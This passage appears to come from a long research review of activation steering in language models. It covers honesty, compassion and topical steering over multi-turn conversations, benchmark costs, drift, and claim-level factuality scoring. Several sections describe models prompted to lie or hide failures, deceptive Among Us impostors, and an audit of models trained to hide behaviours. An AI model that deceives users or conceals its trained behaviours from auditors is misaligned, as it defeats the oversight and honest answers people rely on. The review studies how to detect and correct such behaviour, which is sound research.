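| −4 | 36 | 15 | 28 |
| −0.5 | 39.5 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 43 | 3 | 3 |

Fixed-strength steering pushes the third token far up the scale, even though that token was already on the honest side. The two adaptive methods don't move it. They differ most on the second token, which is just below the boundary. Target steering moves it to 15, while mirror steering barely moves it.

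The classifier learns its boundary from averages over whole replies, but the program applies it to single tokens. Single tokens vary more than averages, so some tokens in an honest reply will probably fall below the boundary and be steered unnecessarily.

### How the conversations worked

The researchers mainly tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and repeated the tests on Qwen3.6-27B. In each test, they gave the model a malicious system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive and tried to counteract it with steering. They compared the results with two unsteered runs, one with the malicious prompt and one with a prompt to be honest or compassionate.

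The researchers chose the steering layer and strength using single replies. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. The researchers kept the setting with the highest trait score among those whose coherence was at least 90% of the well-prompted model's. The team's blog post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, reports that the chosen settings raised Llama's honesty score on single replies from about 23 to between 62 and 77. With an honest prompt and no steering, the score was about 93.

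Each conversation was between two copies of the same model. One was the steered assistant with the malicious prompt, and the other played the user without steering. In 20 honesty conversations, the assistant was an agent hiding several aspects of a failure, and the user asked about one aspect per turn for five turns. In 40 compassion conversations, the user was a distressed person who sought support for ten turns.

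The researchers measured repetition between replies in two ways:

- **Sentence reuse** is the share of sentences in a reply that closely match a sentence from an earlier turn. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.8.
- **Cross-turn 4-gram repetition** is the share of a reply's distinct four-word sequences that also occurred in an earlier turn. If a reply contains 100 such sequences and 20 of them occurred before, the score is 20%.

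Sentence reuse detects points the model repeats in slightly different words, while 4-gram repetition detects exact phrases. Both tend to rise during any conversation because each new reply has more earlier text to match.

### Honesty over five turns

All three methods kept the model honest and coherent for five turns, and fixed-strength steering produced the most repetition. The earlier version of the paper, which has more detailed figures, used 20 honesty conversations on subjects such as ancient Egypt, genetics and the Titanic. The user made false claims from a fixed script, and the malicious prompt told the model to confirm them.

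Honesty rose during these conversations with every steering method, reaching about 70 by turn 4 (apparently the last of five, counting from 0). The dishonest model stayed below 8 without steering. Coherence stayed above 90, close to the honestly prompted model's 93 or 94. The model reused about 35% of its sentences at turn 4 with fixed-strength steering, more than with either adaptive method.

The model wrote normal replies that resembled its previous ones. Repetition within a single reply stayed below 5% under all three methods, so the model wasn't stuck in loops. Some of the resemblance may be harmless, since it is reasonable to restate a few facts when correcting five false claims about the same subject.

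The model's own earlier replies might have caused the rise in honesty. Once it has corrected two false claims, the conversation contains examples of it disagreeing with the user, and a third correction fits that pattern. The later claims in the script could also have been easier to correct. The unsteered model's score did not rise in the same way, but it was too close to zero to be much evidence of how hard the claims were.

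### Compassion over ten turns

The compassion conversations were twice as long and went less well. These are the earlier version's results for Llama, averaged over 20 conversations:

| Run | Compassion, first → last turn | Coherence | Sentence reuse, last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate prompt, unsteered | 80 → 75 | Above 85 throughout | 45% |
| Fixed-strength steering | 79 → 75 | 90 → 70 | 85% |
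| Target steering | 75 → 75 | Above 85 throughout | 60% |
| Mirror steering | 70 → 55 | Above 85 throughout | 40% |

Fixed-strength steering scored as well on compassion as the compassionate prompt, but its coherence fell to 70. The rule for choosing settings required at least 90% of the well-prompted model's coherence. That model scored 94 on single replies, so the minimum was about 85. The fixed-strength setting met the minimum on single replies but would have failed it by the end of a conversation. If coherence fell steadily, it would have dropped below the minimum by the fourth turn.

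With fixed-strength steering, coherence fell by 20 points over ten turns, while the activations' average projection onto the steering direction stayed at about 39. The pushes were therefore not adding up along that direction. Length alone can't explain the fall either, because the unsteered model stayed coherent in conversations of the same length. The remaining possible causes are the text the steered model had already written, the altered keys and values in the cache, and a harmful effect of the same push in a longer context. The experiment doesn't separate them.

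Mirror steering produced the least repetition but lost much of its effect. By the last turn, its compassion score was 20 points below that of the unsteered compassionate model. Target steering kept its score steady with moderate repetition. None of the methods matched the compassionate prompt on every measure.

The rise in sentence reuse is harder to interpret than the fall in coherence. Suppose that every reply has ten sentences and that a new sentence has a fixed chance q of matching any given earlier one. With k earlier sentences, the expected reuse is

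1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

At q = 0.5%, reuse rises from 5% in the second reply to 36% in the tenth, even though the model's tendency to repeat itself stays the same. Under the same assumptions, the last-turn figures correspond to a q of about 0.7% for the unsteered compassionate model, 0.6% for mirror steering, 1.0% for target steering and 2.1% for fixed-strength steering, which made a match roughly three times as likely as it was without steering.

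The same calculation suggests that reuse with the honesty vector might not have stayed at 35% for long. If q had remained constant, reuse would have reached about 62% by the tenth turn, and it would have been higher if each repetition made further repetition more likely. Researchers could check for this by converting the score at each turn into q and seeing whether q rises.

The two tests differ in too many ways to show that an honesty vector is safer than a compassion vector. A distressed user repeatedly invites the same expressions of sympathy, which may be why even the unsteered model reused 45% of its sentences. The simulated user in the compassion conversations also read the assistant's repetitive replies and could become repetitive in response. In the earlier honesty test, the user followed a script, so the assistant's replies could not affect what the user said.

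In the earlier version's conversations, the program steered every token, including the system prompt and the user's messages. Steering every token gave stronger results on single replies, possibly because it weakened the malicious prompt before the model started to answer. For honesty with target steering on Llama, the score was 84 with all tokens steered and 70 with only the reply steered. Because the program always steered the user's messages in these conversations, they can't show whether leaving those messages unsteered would have reduced repetition.

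### The cost on ordinary requests

When a prompt is malicious, part of each steering push goes into cancelling the prompt's pull away from honesty. An ordinary prompt has no such pull, so the same push may do more harm. Herbster and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and MMLU. AlpacaEval compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's, so a 50% win rate means no loss. MT-Bench scores 80 multi-turn conversations.

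On Llama, fixed-strength steering lowered the scores on all three benchmarks even at the chosen settings, and performance collapsed at higher strengths. The table shows honesty steering's results on AlpacaEval and on the honesty benchmark MASK. The figures come from *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*.

| Llama-3.3-70B | AlpacaEval win rate | MASK honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% by definition | 53.6% |
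| Fixed-strength steering | about 9% | 77.1% |
| Target steering | about 9% | 81.2% |
| Mirror steering | about 42% | 75.5% |

A win rate of 9% means the judge preferred the unsteered model's answer about 91% of the time. Target steering scored highest for honesty on MASK, about six points above mirror steering, but it reduced general usefulness far more. Mirror steering therefore looks like the better choice for a long-running assistant.

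The loss under target steering is surprising because the method is supposed to leave honest tokens alone. The researchers traced the loss to Llama's activations on ordinary tasks, which lie close to the honesty boundary or below it. Target steering therefore treats them as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target. Mirror steering moves the same tokens only slightly, as with the token at −0.5 in the example.

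The problem doesn't occur with every model or vector. On Qwen3.6-27B, target steering changed the MMLU score by at most about 0.6 points for honesty and 2.5 for compassion. In the earlier version of the paper, where the honesty vector came from factual questions, target steering kept Llama's AlpacaEval win rate near or above 50%. Changing the training examples was apparently enough to make a harmless setting damaging. Anyone using the method would need to check where ordinary text falls relative to the boundary before leaving the steering on.

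The benchmarks also weaken the finding that coherence held up. In a further test, Herbster and colleagues used fixed-strength steering to move Llama away from toxicity. At a strength of 3, the steered model's coherence score was 90.5, about three points below the well-prompted model's, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 6%. The two results come from slightly different layers and different prompts, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Still, they show that text can be grammatical and fluent but much less useful. Answers in the five-turn honesty conversations could have become less useful in a similar way without this showing in their coherence scores.

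Very strong honesty steering can also make answers too short to repeat anything. FriendliAI's model card *qwen3.6 27b honesty steering neutral band c8* describes an adapter (a small set of weight changes) that pushes Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty. It reports that 13 of 112 responses shrank to three words or fewer. The set-up differs from the conversation tests, but a three-word reply would score well on every measure of repetition.

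The researchers were about 80% confident that the adaptive methods substantially reduce the loss of capability, but only about 40% confident that the steering could run all the time without a search for the right layer and threshold in each new deployment. The second estimate is more relevant here because a long conversation requires continuous steering.

### Honesty without a malicious prompt

The honesty vector also worked on dishonesty that wasn't caused by the kind of prompt used to build the vector. On Qwen3.6-27B, steering raised the MASK score from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%, depending on the method. The earlier version also reported a stricter MASK score, which requires the model to stay honest under all ten prompts that pressure it to lie about the same fact. Steering raised that score less convincingly. The stricter test is similar to a conversation in which a user asks the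 same thing in different ways.

The longest interactions were games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors have to deceive the other players, the crewmates. The researchers steered only the impostors toward honesty. On Llama, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The researchers left out fixed-strength steering because it made the text incoherent, and an impostor that writes nonsense would lose whether or not it was honest.

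The same concern applies to target steering. Its impostors wrote coherently, but the method had lowered Llama's AlpacaEval score as much as fixed-strength steering did, so the impostors may have lost some games through poor play rather than honesty. The result for mirror steering is more convincing because that method left general ability mostly intact. For both methods, the win rate measures how a game ends, not whether the impostors' messages got worse from round to round.

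Two other tests used versions of Llama with altered weights. In AuditBench, an investigator agent tries to uncover a behaviour that developers have trained a model to hide. With the honesty vector as a tool, the agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The other test used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Target steering raised its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, but only reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2%. Both tests are evidence that the direction still works after further training. That matters for its usefulness as a safety tool but has little bearing on long texts.

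### From honesty to correct facts

Admitting a known failure requires no knowledge of the outside world, so the earlier test, in which the model corrected false claims, is closer to truthfulness steering. That test's steering vector came from 90 scenarios about topics such as weak medical studies, common myths and mistaken beliefs. In one, the user says that Einstein failed mathematics at school. A 70-billion-parameter model could very likely answer most of these correctly, and it gave false answers because the system prompt instructed it to. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, call such cases failures of honesty, not of accuracy. The judge received the correct answer to each question and checked whether the reply disclosed or suppressed it, so a reply that corrected the Einstein myth but invented the name of his teacher would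 not necessarily get a lower honesty score.

The judge's scores for conversations also lack an independent check. The researchers compared its choice of settings with other evidence, including how similar steered replies were to honest ones and how probable the unsteered model found the steered text. These checks covered only single replies, and the probability measure used only the first 50 tokens. The researchers also had the same judge compare pairs of replies, but any bias in its scores would probably affect those comparisons too.

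With only 20 honesty conversations, small differences between the methods are also uncertain. The larger limitation is that these conversations stopped after five turns, and the longer tests use other kinds of vector. If coherence under fixed-strength compassion steering fell at a steady rate, it would still have been at about 81 after five turns, so a five-turn test would have missed more than half of the decline.

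## How do other steering vectors fare over ten to twenty turns?

Under compassion steering, replies became less coherent over ten turns, but a steered conversation can also fail while every reply stays coherent. The steered trait may fade until the replies read like an unsteered model's, or the model may keep writing fluently in the steered direction but stop answering the user's latest request. A single score for steering success can't distinguish these failures from incoherent text.

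Two studies from 2026 followed steered models, one for twenty turns and the other for ten. Both steered mainly toward topics and kinds of wording, such as islands or pharmaceutical terms, which are much easier to detect in a reply than truthfulness.

### Taking unrelated variation out of the vector

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran the twenty-turn test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* to evaluate a new way of building vectors. Example texts for a concept usually share other features too. If most of the texts about fishing are also first-person stories, the average difference between them and other texts includes "story" as well as "fishing", and steering pushes the model toward both.

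Their method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), uses examples of many concepts. It first measures how far the target concept lies from the centre of all of them:

δ = μₜ − μ_G

Here μₜ is the average activation for the target concept and μ_G is the mean of all the concepts' averages. For each concept c, CCS also computes a matrix S_c, which records how far that concept's examples spread from the centre in every direction. It then computes

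A = Sₜ − r × (average S_c of the other concepts)

For any direction, A gives the target's spread minus r times the average spread of the other concepts. CCS keeps the k directions with the highest values and discards the part of δ that lies outside them.

Suppose there are only two directions. The fishing texts have a spread of 9 along the first and 16 along the second, while the other concepts have average spreads of 1 and 20. With r = 1, the directions score 8 and −4. If k = 1, CCS keeps only the first direction, although the fishing texts spread further along the second.

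The researchers tested the filter on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that rates each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean. They deliberately took about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. Without the filter, the vector pointed mostly toward that topic (cosine similarity 0.85), and the score fell to 0.306 from 0.565 with balanced examples. With the filter, the similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.543, or 88% of the filtered score with balanced examples. The filter therefore removes unrelated content, at least in single replies.

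### Twenty turns with topical vectors

Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward five AxBench concepts: textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative art criticism, mathematics, and islands and other places. They ran 30 conversations with each method, six per concept. After the opening request, the user asked 19 fixed follow-up questions that made sense only in light of the earlier replies. Each reply could be up to 300 tokens long. They chose each method's settings using only the opening reply.

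A judge model rated each reply on its use of the concept and on its fluency, and a 1 out of 2 was enough to pass each test. This is lenient, because a 1 allows noticeable errors or an awkward mention of the concept. The table shows the percentage of replies in each category, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three. The study reports how many replies passed each test and how many passed both. The other columns are calculated from those figures by subtraction, so rounding can put them off by a point.

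| Method | On-concept and fluent | On-concept, not fluent | Fluent, off-concept | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 36 → 10 | 15 → 40 | 29 → 3 | 20 → 47 |
| Linear-AcT | 52 → 37 | 14 → 22 | 31 → 39 | 3 → 2 |
| CCS | 93 → 80 | 2 → 18 | 5 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 29 | 0 → 0 |
| Unsteered | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 98 | 0 → 0 |

With CAA, about half of the replies were on-concept at both the start and the end, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% as the model got stuck in repetition loops. A test that measured only the concept would have missed this decline. With a system prompt that told the model to work the concept into its responses, every reply stayed fluent, but fewer replies contained the concept over time.

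Linear-AcT, which changes the activations in several layers to resemble those of on-concept texts, lost some of both the concept and its fluency. CCS kept the concept in nearly every reply, so its decline came almost entirely from declining fluency. The share of its replies that failed the fluency test rose from 2% at the start to 17% at the end, though it still held up far better than CAA.

The unsteered and prompted models stayed fluent for all twenty turns, so length alone can't explain why the text deteriorated. The researchers attribute the other methods' decline to the steered KV cache, but the test does not separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the steered words.

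CAA may also have collapsed partly because its push was so strong. In this study α is a fraction of each activation's own length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

In the single-reply experiments on the same model, the search yielded an α of 0.9 or 1.0 for CAA on four of these five concepts, so the added vector was about as long as the activation itself. For CCS, α was between 0.5 and 0.7. The search maximised the AxBench score without requiring a minimum level of fluency, which explains how a third of CAA's replies could already be failing at the start of the conversations. A weaker CAA vector might have lasted longer, but it would also have expressed the concept less. CCS would probably still have done better, since in single replies it expressed concepts more strongly than CAA at the same level of fluency. But the conversations don't show how much of its advantage comes from the cleaner direction and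 how much from weaker steering.

The researchers used greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, which makes loops more likely. The judge rated each reply's fluency without comparing it to earlier replies, so a reply that copied the previous one word for word could still pass. Herbster and colleagues' measures of repetition between turns would have detected such copying.

With only 30 conversations per method, CCS's final lead over the system prompt, 80% to 71%, could be chance. CAA's loss of fluency is too large to be chance. In a separate study of single replies, the judge's fluency ratings correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.19), mainly because people gave most replies full marks while the judge often gave a 1. Both scores count as a pass in the test used here, so the disagreement matters less than the correlation suggests.

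### Ten turns with a trained adapter

*DIAL* (2026) found the opposite pattern, in which control faded. DIAL is an adapter, a small trained network attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. It reads a written instruction, such as "write like Shakespeare", and steers the model to follow it, even when the instruction is not in the prompt.

To train the adapter, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction in its prompt, and combined them as

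p ∝ p(without)^(1−a) × p(with)^a

The number a sets how closely the model should follow the instruction. Setting a = 1 gives the ordinary prompted model, and a = 2 exaggerates the instruction's effect. If the instruction raises a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, a = 2 gives the word a weight of 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4 before rescaling. The adapter learned to reproduce these probabilities by steering alone.

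DIAL is an adaptive steering method that computes a new direction and threshold at every token. It moves the activation only when the activation falls short of the threshold, and only as far as needed, then adjusts its length. The steering is quite gentle, with an average change of about 13% of the activation's length at a = 2 on Gemma-2-9B.

For each concept in the conversation test, the user made ten separate AxBench requests in a row, and all the replies stayed in the context. DIAL steered every token at a = 2. In the comparison run, only the user's first message contained an instruction to express the concept. Two judge models gave the ratings.

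In the first reply, DIAL scored 1.55 out of 2 for the concept and the prompted model 1.44. By the second reply, DIAL had dropped to 1.13 and the prompted model to 0.64. After ten turns the scores were as follows, with the unsteered model at about 0.16 for the concept:

| Method, turn 10 | Concept | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DIAL | 0.69 | 0.75 |
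| Instruction in every message | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Instruction in every message, plus DIAL | 1.62 | 1.47 |

Steering every token preserved far more of the concept than giving an instruction once, but less than repeating the instruction. Combining the two worked best.

To check whether the later requests were simply harder to combine with the concept, the researchers also gave the steered model each request without the earlier conversation. Over turns 2 to 10, DIAL scored 0.65 points lower in the conversation than on the same requests asked alone, so the earlier turns caused the loss. Few long tests of steering include this control, although it is easy to run and would work for any vector.

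AxBench's overall score is a harmonic mean, so a reply with no trace of the concept scores zero however well it reads. A falling overall score alone therefore doesn't show whether the steering is weakening or the text is getting worse. But at turn 10, DIAL's average overall score was slightly higher than its concept score, which would be impossible if most of the replies that still expressed the concept were garbled or irrelevant. The decline was probably mainly due to the concept fading, though the published scores don't show fluency turn by turn.

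The fading occurred largely because the researchers had trained the adapter only on single requests, so it had never learned how strongly to steer when the model was also processing earlier turns. They trained another version with one to four unrelated turns placed before half of the requests. Its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, about as high as the score from repeating the instruction in every message. The extra training increased the computing time from roughly 4 to 12 GPU-hours.

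A fixed vector tuned on single replies has the same weakness. The formatting vector that Luo and colleagues tested also lost much of its effect in long prompts.

### Drift without a vector

Prompted models stopped following their instruction at very different rates in the two studies. In the twenty-turn test, 71% of prompted replies still contained the concept at the end, while in the DIAL test it had nearly vanished by turn 10. Several differences could explain this. The studies used different models, and one put the instruction in the system prompt while the other put it in the first user message. The follow-up questions in the twenty-turn test also referred back to earlier replies, which could lead a model that had written about islands to mention them again. The DIAL conversations moved to a new request each time, so an earlier answer about islands had little bearing on the next request.

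This also means the twenty-turn test probably overstates how long control lasts. CAA's steady 50% may partly reflect earlier words still in the context, not just the vector's continued effect. Mixing steered and unsteered turns, as *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) did for empathy and negotiation, would help separate the two.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured drift in models without steering. They gave a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and computed how much the test model's next-token probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's. In one task, the model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user increasingly asked for changes that conflicted with the rules. In another, models played customers with fixed goals in shopping and airline conversations.

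The divergence fluctuated around a steady level and did not keep growing. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted the change from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

which gives a steady level of −a/b. They interpret a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back after it drifts. But the formula can also be written as Dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + b)Dₜ. For Llama-3.1-70B, b was −1.05, so one turn's divergence had almost no bearing on the next. Random variation around a constant average would give the same result without any restoring force. The finding that drift didn't grow over eight turns still stands.

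In the rewriting task, reminders of the goal lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes the shift as consistently downward. In the customer conversations, reminders reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's ratings from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The size of this benefit is uncertain because another table in the paper gives different values, but repeated instructions also helped in the DIAL test.

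Without steering, the main risk over ten or twenty turns is that a model stops following its instructions. Steering caused the loops that Xenos and colleagues observed under CAA.

### Fluent answers to the wrong question

In the twenty-turn test, the researchers rated relevance only for the first reply, because the follow-up questions made sense only in context and the judge did not see that context. A later reply could therefore count as a success even if it ignored the question completely.

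In one single-reply example, a user asked Qwen3-8B about a company's total profit over four quarters while researchers used Linear-AcT to steer the model toward accountability. The model wrote a fluent paragraph on personal choices and collective responsibility that would have passed the twenty-turn test, even though it never mentioned profit.

With CCS, the model failed less obviously on the same question. It discussed the quarterly percentages but explained them as a measure of "the accountability of each quarter's actions". This explanation is wrong, but the judge gave the answer full marks for relevance and fluency. A steered conversation could contain many such answers without its score dropping.

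*DIAL* included relevance in its overall score at every turn, so its ten-turn results are more useful on this point. But AxBench's relevance score measures only whether a reply is on the topic of the request, and explicitly excludes whether it is informative.

### From topics to truthfulness

A topical vector usually pushes the model toward a subject the user didn't ask about, such as islands in an answer about profits, so it conflicts with the question from the start. Truthfulness rarely conflicts with a question in this way, so topical tests probably overstate how much a truthfulness vector would distract a model from its task.

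The risk of broken text is more likely to carry over, because it depends partly on steering strength. On TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, the search by Xenos and colleagues selected strengths of 0.7 and 0.9 for CCS on the two halves of the questions, at least as high as those it selected for the five topics. For CAA it selected 0.6, well below most of the topical values. Nobody has tested these truthfulness vectors over twenty turns.

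It is less clear that the CCS filter would protect a truthfulness vector over a long conversation. On AxBench, CCS worked best when it compared the target with 10 to 20 other concepts, but TruthfulQA has only true and false answers. With only two groups, each lies equally far from the centre in opposite directions, so the distance between them cancels out of A when r = 1, the value the search usually chose. The filter then keeps directions along which true answers vary more than false ones, rather than removing the influence of many other topics. On short answers, it still raised Llama-3.1-8B's truthfulness-times-informativeness score from 51.8 to 80.3.

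Truthfulness steering can also have a recognisable style that later replies might copy. When asked who really collects baby teeth from under a pillow, Qwen3-8B without steering replied that it had no comment. Under CCS, it said that the belief in fairies was a myth. Under another steering method, it said there was no evidence that anyone collects baby teeth. The judges rated both steered answers true and informative, although neither mentioned parents and the second was wrong.

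Fading would be harder to notice with a truthfulness vector than with a topical one. The topic disappears from the text when a topical vector loses its effect, but a model that loses truthfulness steering goes back to its ordinary answers, most of which may be correct. A test would need questions that the unsteered model tends to get wrong, asked both late in a conversation and on their own, as in the DIAL study. That study's closest experiment to truthfulness steered the model toward a persona that hallucinates, and only in single replies.

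## Does steering make long answers more factual?

Few studies have tested truthfulness steering on long factual answers. In the most detailed one, from 2023, ITI generally raised the share of correct claims in biographies and medical answers, but it never added correct claims and removed false ones at the same time. In a 2025 test on longer answers, steering changed the share of correct claims by a percentage point or less. Both results depend on how researchers score answers that mix true and false claims.

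### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Even a single sentence of a biography can be partly true, so Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, proposed scoring each claim separately. Their measure, FActScore, takes three steps:

1. Split the response into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "She was a Polish chemist born in 1867" becomes three claims, about her nationality, profession and year of birth.
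2. Check each claim against a chosen source, usually Wikipedia.
3. Divide the number of supported claims, S, by the total number of claims, N.

A response's factual precision is P = S/N, and a model's score is its average precision over all the prompts it answers. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so later studies mostly use language models to split and check responses.

Precision doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader, and the average leaves out refusals. When people checked ChatGPT's biographies in 2023, it scored 58.3%, but it had declined to write 14% of those requested. If each refusal had counted as zero, the score would have been 50.0%.

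A second score, F1 at K, also rewards detail. Researchers use it with LongFact, a benchmark that *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes as 2,280 prompts calling for long answers on 38 topics. K is the number of correct claims that a full answer should contain. Recall is the share of that number the answer reaches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

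Suppose K is 30, and steering makes an answer shorter but more accurate:

| Answer | Correct claims | Precision | Recall at 30 | F1 at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 21 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Steered | 12 of 15 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The steered answer has higher precision but a much lower F1. Which answer has the higher F1 depends on K, the number of correct claims needed for full recall. If K were ten, both answers would have full recall, and the steered one would have the higher F1, 0.89 to 0.82. Some studies fix K in advance, but *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a scoring method that sets it to the median number of supported claims across all the models' responses.

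Precision and F1 have diverged this sharply in practice. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods that sample many answers to a prompt and combine them, using LongFact with K = 128. On a Llama 3 model, a method called FSC raised precision from 90.0% to 92.5% but lowered recall from 70.7% to 47.3%, so F1 fell from 78.8 to 60.2. Its answers contained about 5 fewer false claims each, but also about 30 fewer true ones. The paper's own method reached 92.2% precision and raised F1 to 83.6. None of these methods involves steering, but a steered model that wrote less could produce the same pattern.

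The checking step also makes mistakes. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with them on only 70% of the claims, mainly because it uses a single Wikipedia page and counts anything missing from that page as unsupported. SAFE, which runs several Google searches per claim, agreed on 84% but took 28 minutes per response. Their own checker, which uses Wikipedia first and searches the web only for claims that fail there, agreed on 89%. Min and colleagues report an error of under 2% for their automatic scorer, but they compare its average scores with those from human labels, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. A large difference between two runs scored by the same checker is still informative, but a one-point difference is harder to trust.

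### How broken text can score well

Repetition can raise precision without making an answer more accurate. If an answer makes 20 different claims and 14 are correct, its precision is 0.70. If the model then repeats one of the correct claims 20 more times, 34 of 40 claims are correct and precision rises to 0.85. Recall at 30 rises from 0.47 to 1, and F1 rises from 0.56 to 0.92. Repeating a false claim 20 more times would instead lower precision to 0.35. Removing duplicate claims before scoring avoids both errors.

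*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports an experiment in which repetition rose as hallucination fell. The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B while it wrote 50-token summaries of news articles, using a vector that separates hallucinated from faithful content. Between the strongest setting toward hallucination and the strongest setting away from it, the hallucination rate fell from 0.86 to 0.35, while the repetition rate rose from below 0.05 to 0.84. Judged by hallucination rate alone, the second setting would look better, although most of its output was repetitive. The program added the vector only once, at the start of each summary, so a single strong application was enough to cause the repetition.

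Text that has broken down completely may contain no claims, which leaves precision undefined (0/0). *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) gave a score of zero to answers where strong steering produced nonsense and the claim-splitting model could extract no claims. Its vectors targeted the style of explanations for different groups of readers, but a truthfulness vector would raise the same problem. Leaving such answers out, as FActScore does with refusals, would hide the worst failures, and a steered model's average could rise because its output collapsed on the hardest prompts.

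### Precision falls with length even without steering

Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones for all three systems they tested. They suggested two reasons. Models have seen basic facts such as nationality more often in training, and early errors may lead to later ones, which would be a form of compounding.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of length by asking GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses and musical concepts, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9% over the same range.

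The averages don't show how early precision drops. After the opening facts, the error rate seems to have been roughly constant. If the longer biographies began with the same material as the 100-word ones, and claims were spread evenly over the words, precision was about 90% in both the second hundred words and the next three hundred. Another of the study's tests is consistent with this pattern, with 97.1% of claims correct in the first sentence and 90.8% in the rest.

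The study then tested three explanations. To test whether errors compound, the researchers changed correct facts in the first sentence to false ones, such as a wrong date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, across the whole remainder. Errors clustered a little, with a correlation of about 0.1 between adjacent claims and none between claims further apart.

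A longer context also didn't noticeably reduce precision. The model wrote 200 words about a person's career after a section on their early life. Lengthening the early-life section from about 100 to 400 words changed the career section's precision from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The results supported only one explanation, which is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Precision was 2 to 3 points higher when the model wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life than when it wrote 400 words on either part alone, which required it to find twice as much to say about that part.

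These results make it less likely that steering does growing damage through early factual errors. In unsteered GPT-4o, a wrong date near the start of a biography does not appear to make the rest less accurate. But this is only one model, and a few altered facts in a fluent sentence are a much milder disturbance than a loop or a stretch of incoherent text.

The length effect also distorts comparisons between steered and unsteered answers. A vector that only shortened GPT-4o's biographies from 500 words to 100 would appear to raise precision by 4 points. To measure what steering adds, researchers need to compare answers of equal length, or at least report the number of claims beside the precision.

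### Biographies and medical answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported those numbers in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 1 and Llama 2, write short-paragraph biographies of well-known people and answers to questions about common medical conditions. Each model had first been trained on sample answers to the same kind of prompt. The researchers used ITI as one of the baselines for their own method.

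They gave ITI a better chance than it would have had with a vector from TruthfulQA. They split training answers into claims, labelled each with FActScore, and trained the probes on those labels. The steering directions therefore pointed from incorrect to correct claims about people or medical conditions, the same subjects they tested the model on.

Another baseline was DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers), which chooses each word by comparing the predictions of different layers, without changing the activations. The researchers' own method, factuality tuning, changes the model's weights. It samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. One version, FactTune-FS, scores answers with FActScore. The other, FactTune-MC, uses the model's confidence, estimated by asking it about each claim 20 times and measuring how often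 its answers agree.

The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per response, with the percentage correct in brackets.

| Method | Biographies, Llama 1 | Biographies, Llama 2 | Medical, Llama 1 | Medical, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 / 12.2 (57%) | 12.2 / 5.2 (70%) | 10.8 / 6.3 (63%) | 11.8 / 6.8 (64%) |
| ITI | 11.7 / 6.7 (67%) | 18.5 / 5.8 (76%) | 8.9 / 5.2 (63%) | 11.0 / 4.1 (73%) |
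| DoLa | 11.8 / 3.8 (75%) | 13.4 / 5.8 (70%) | 8.0 / 5.9 (58%) | 9.7 / 4.4 (69%) |
| FactTune-MC | 10.6 / 2.9 (78%) | 11.3 / 2.1 (85%) | 12.3 / 6.9 (64%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70%) |
| FactTune-FS | 14.8 / 3.8 (81%) | 17.1 / 2.0 (90%) | 10.9 / 4.5 (71%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78%) |

Tian and colleagues call a result a strict improvement if correct claims go up and incorrect claims go down. FactTune-FS achieved this in all four columns, although in Llama 1's medical answers the gain in correct claims was tiny. No other method achieved it in any column. The other methods either reduced both correct and incorrect claims or increased both.

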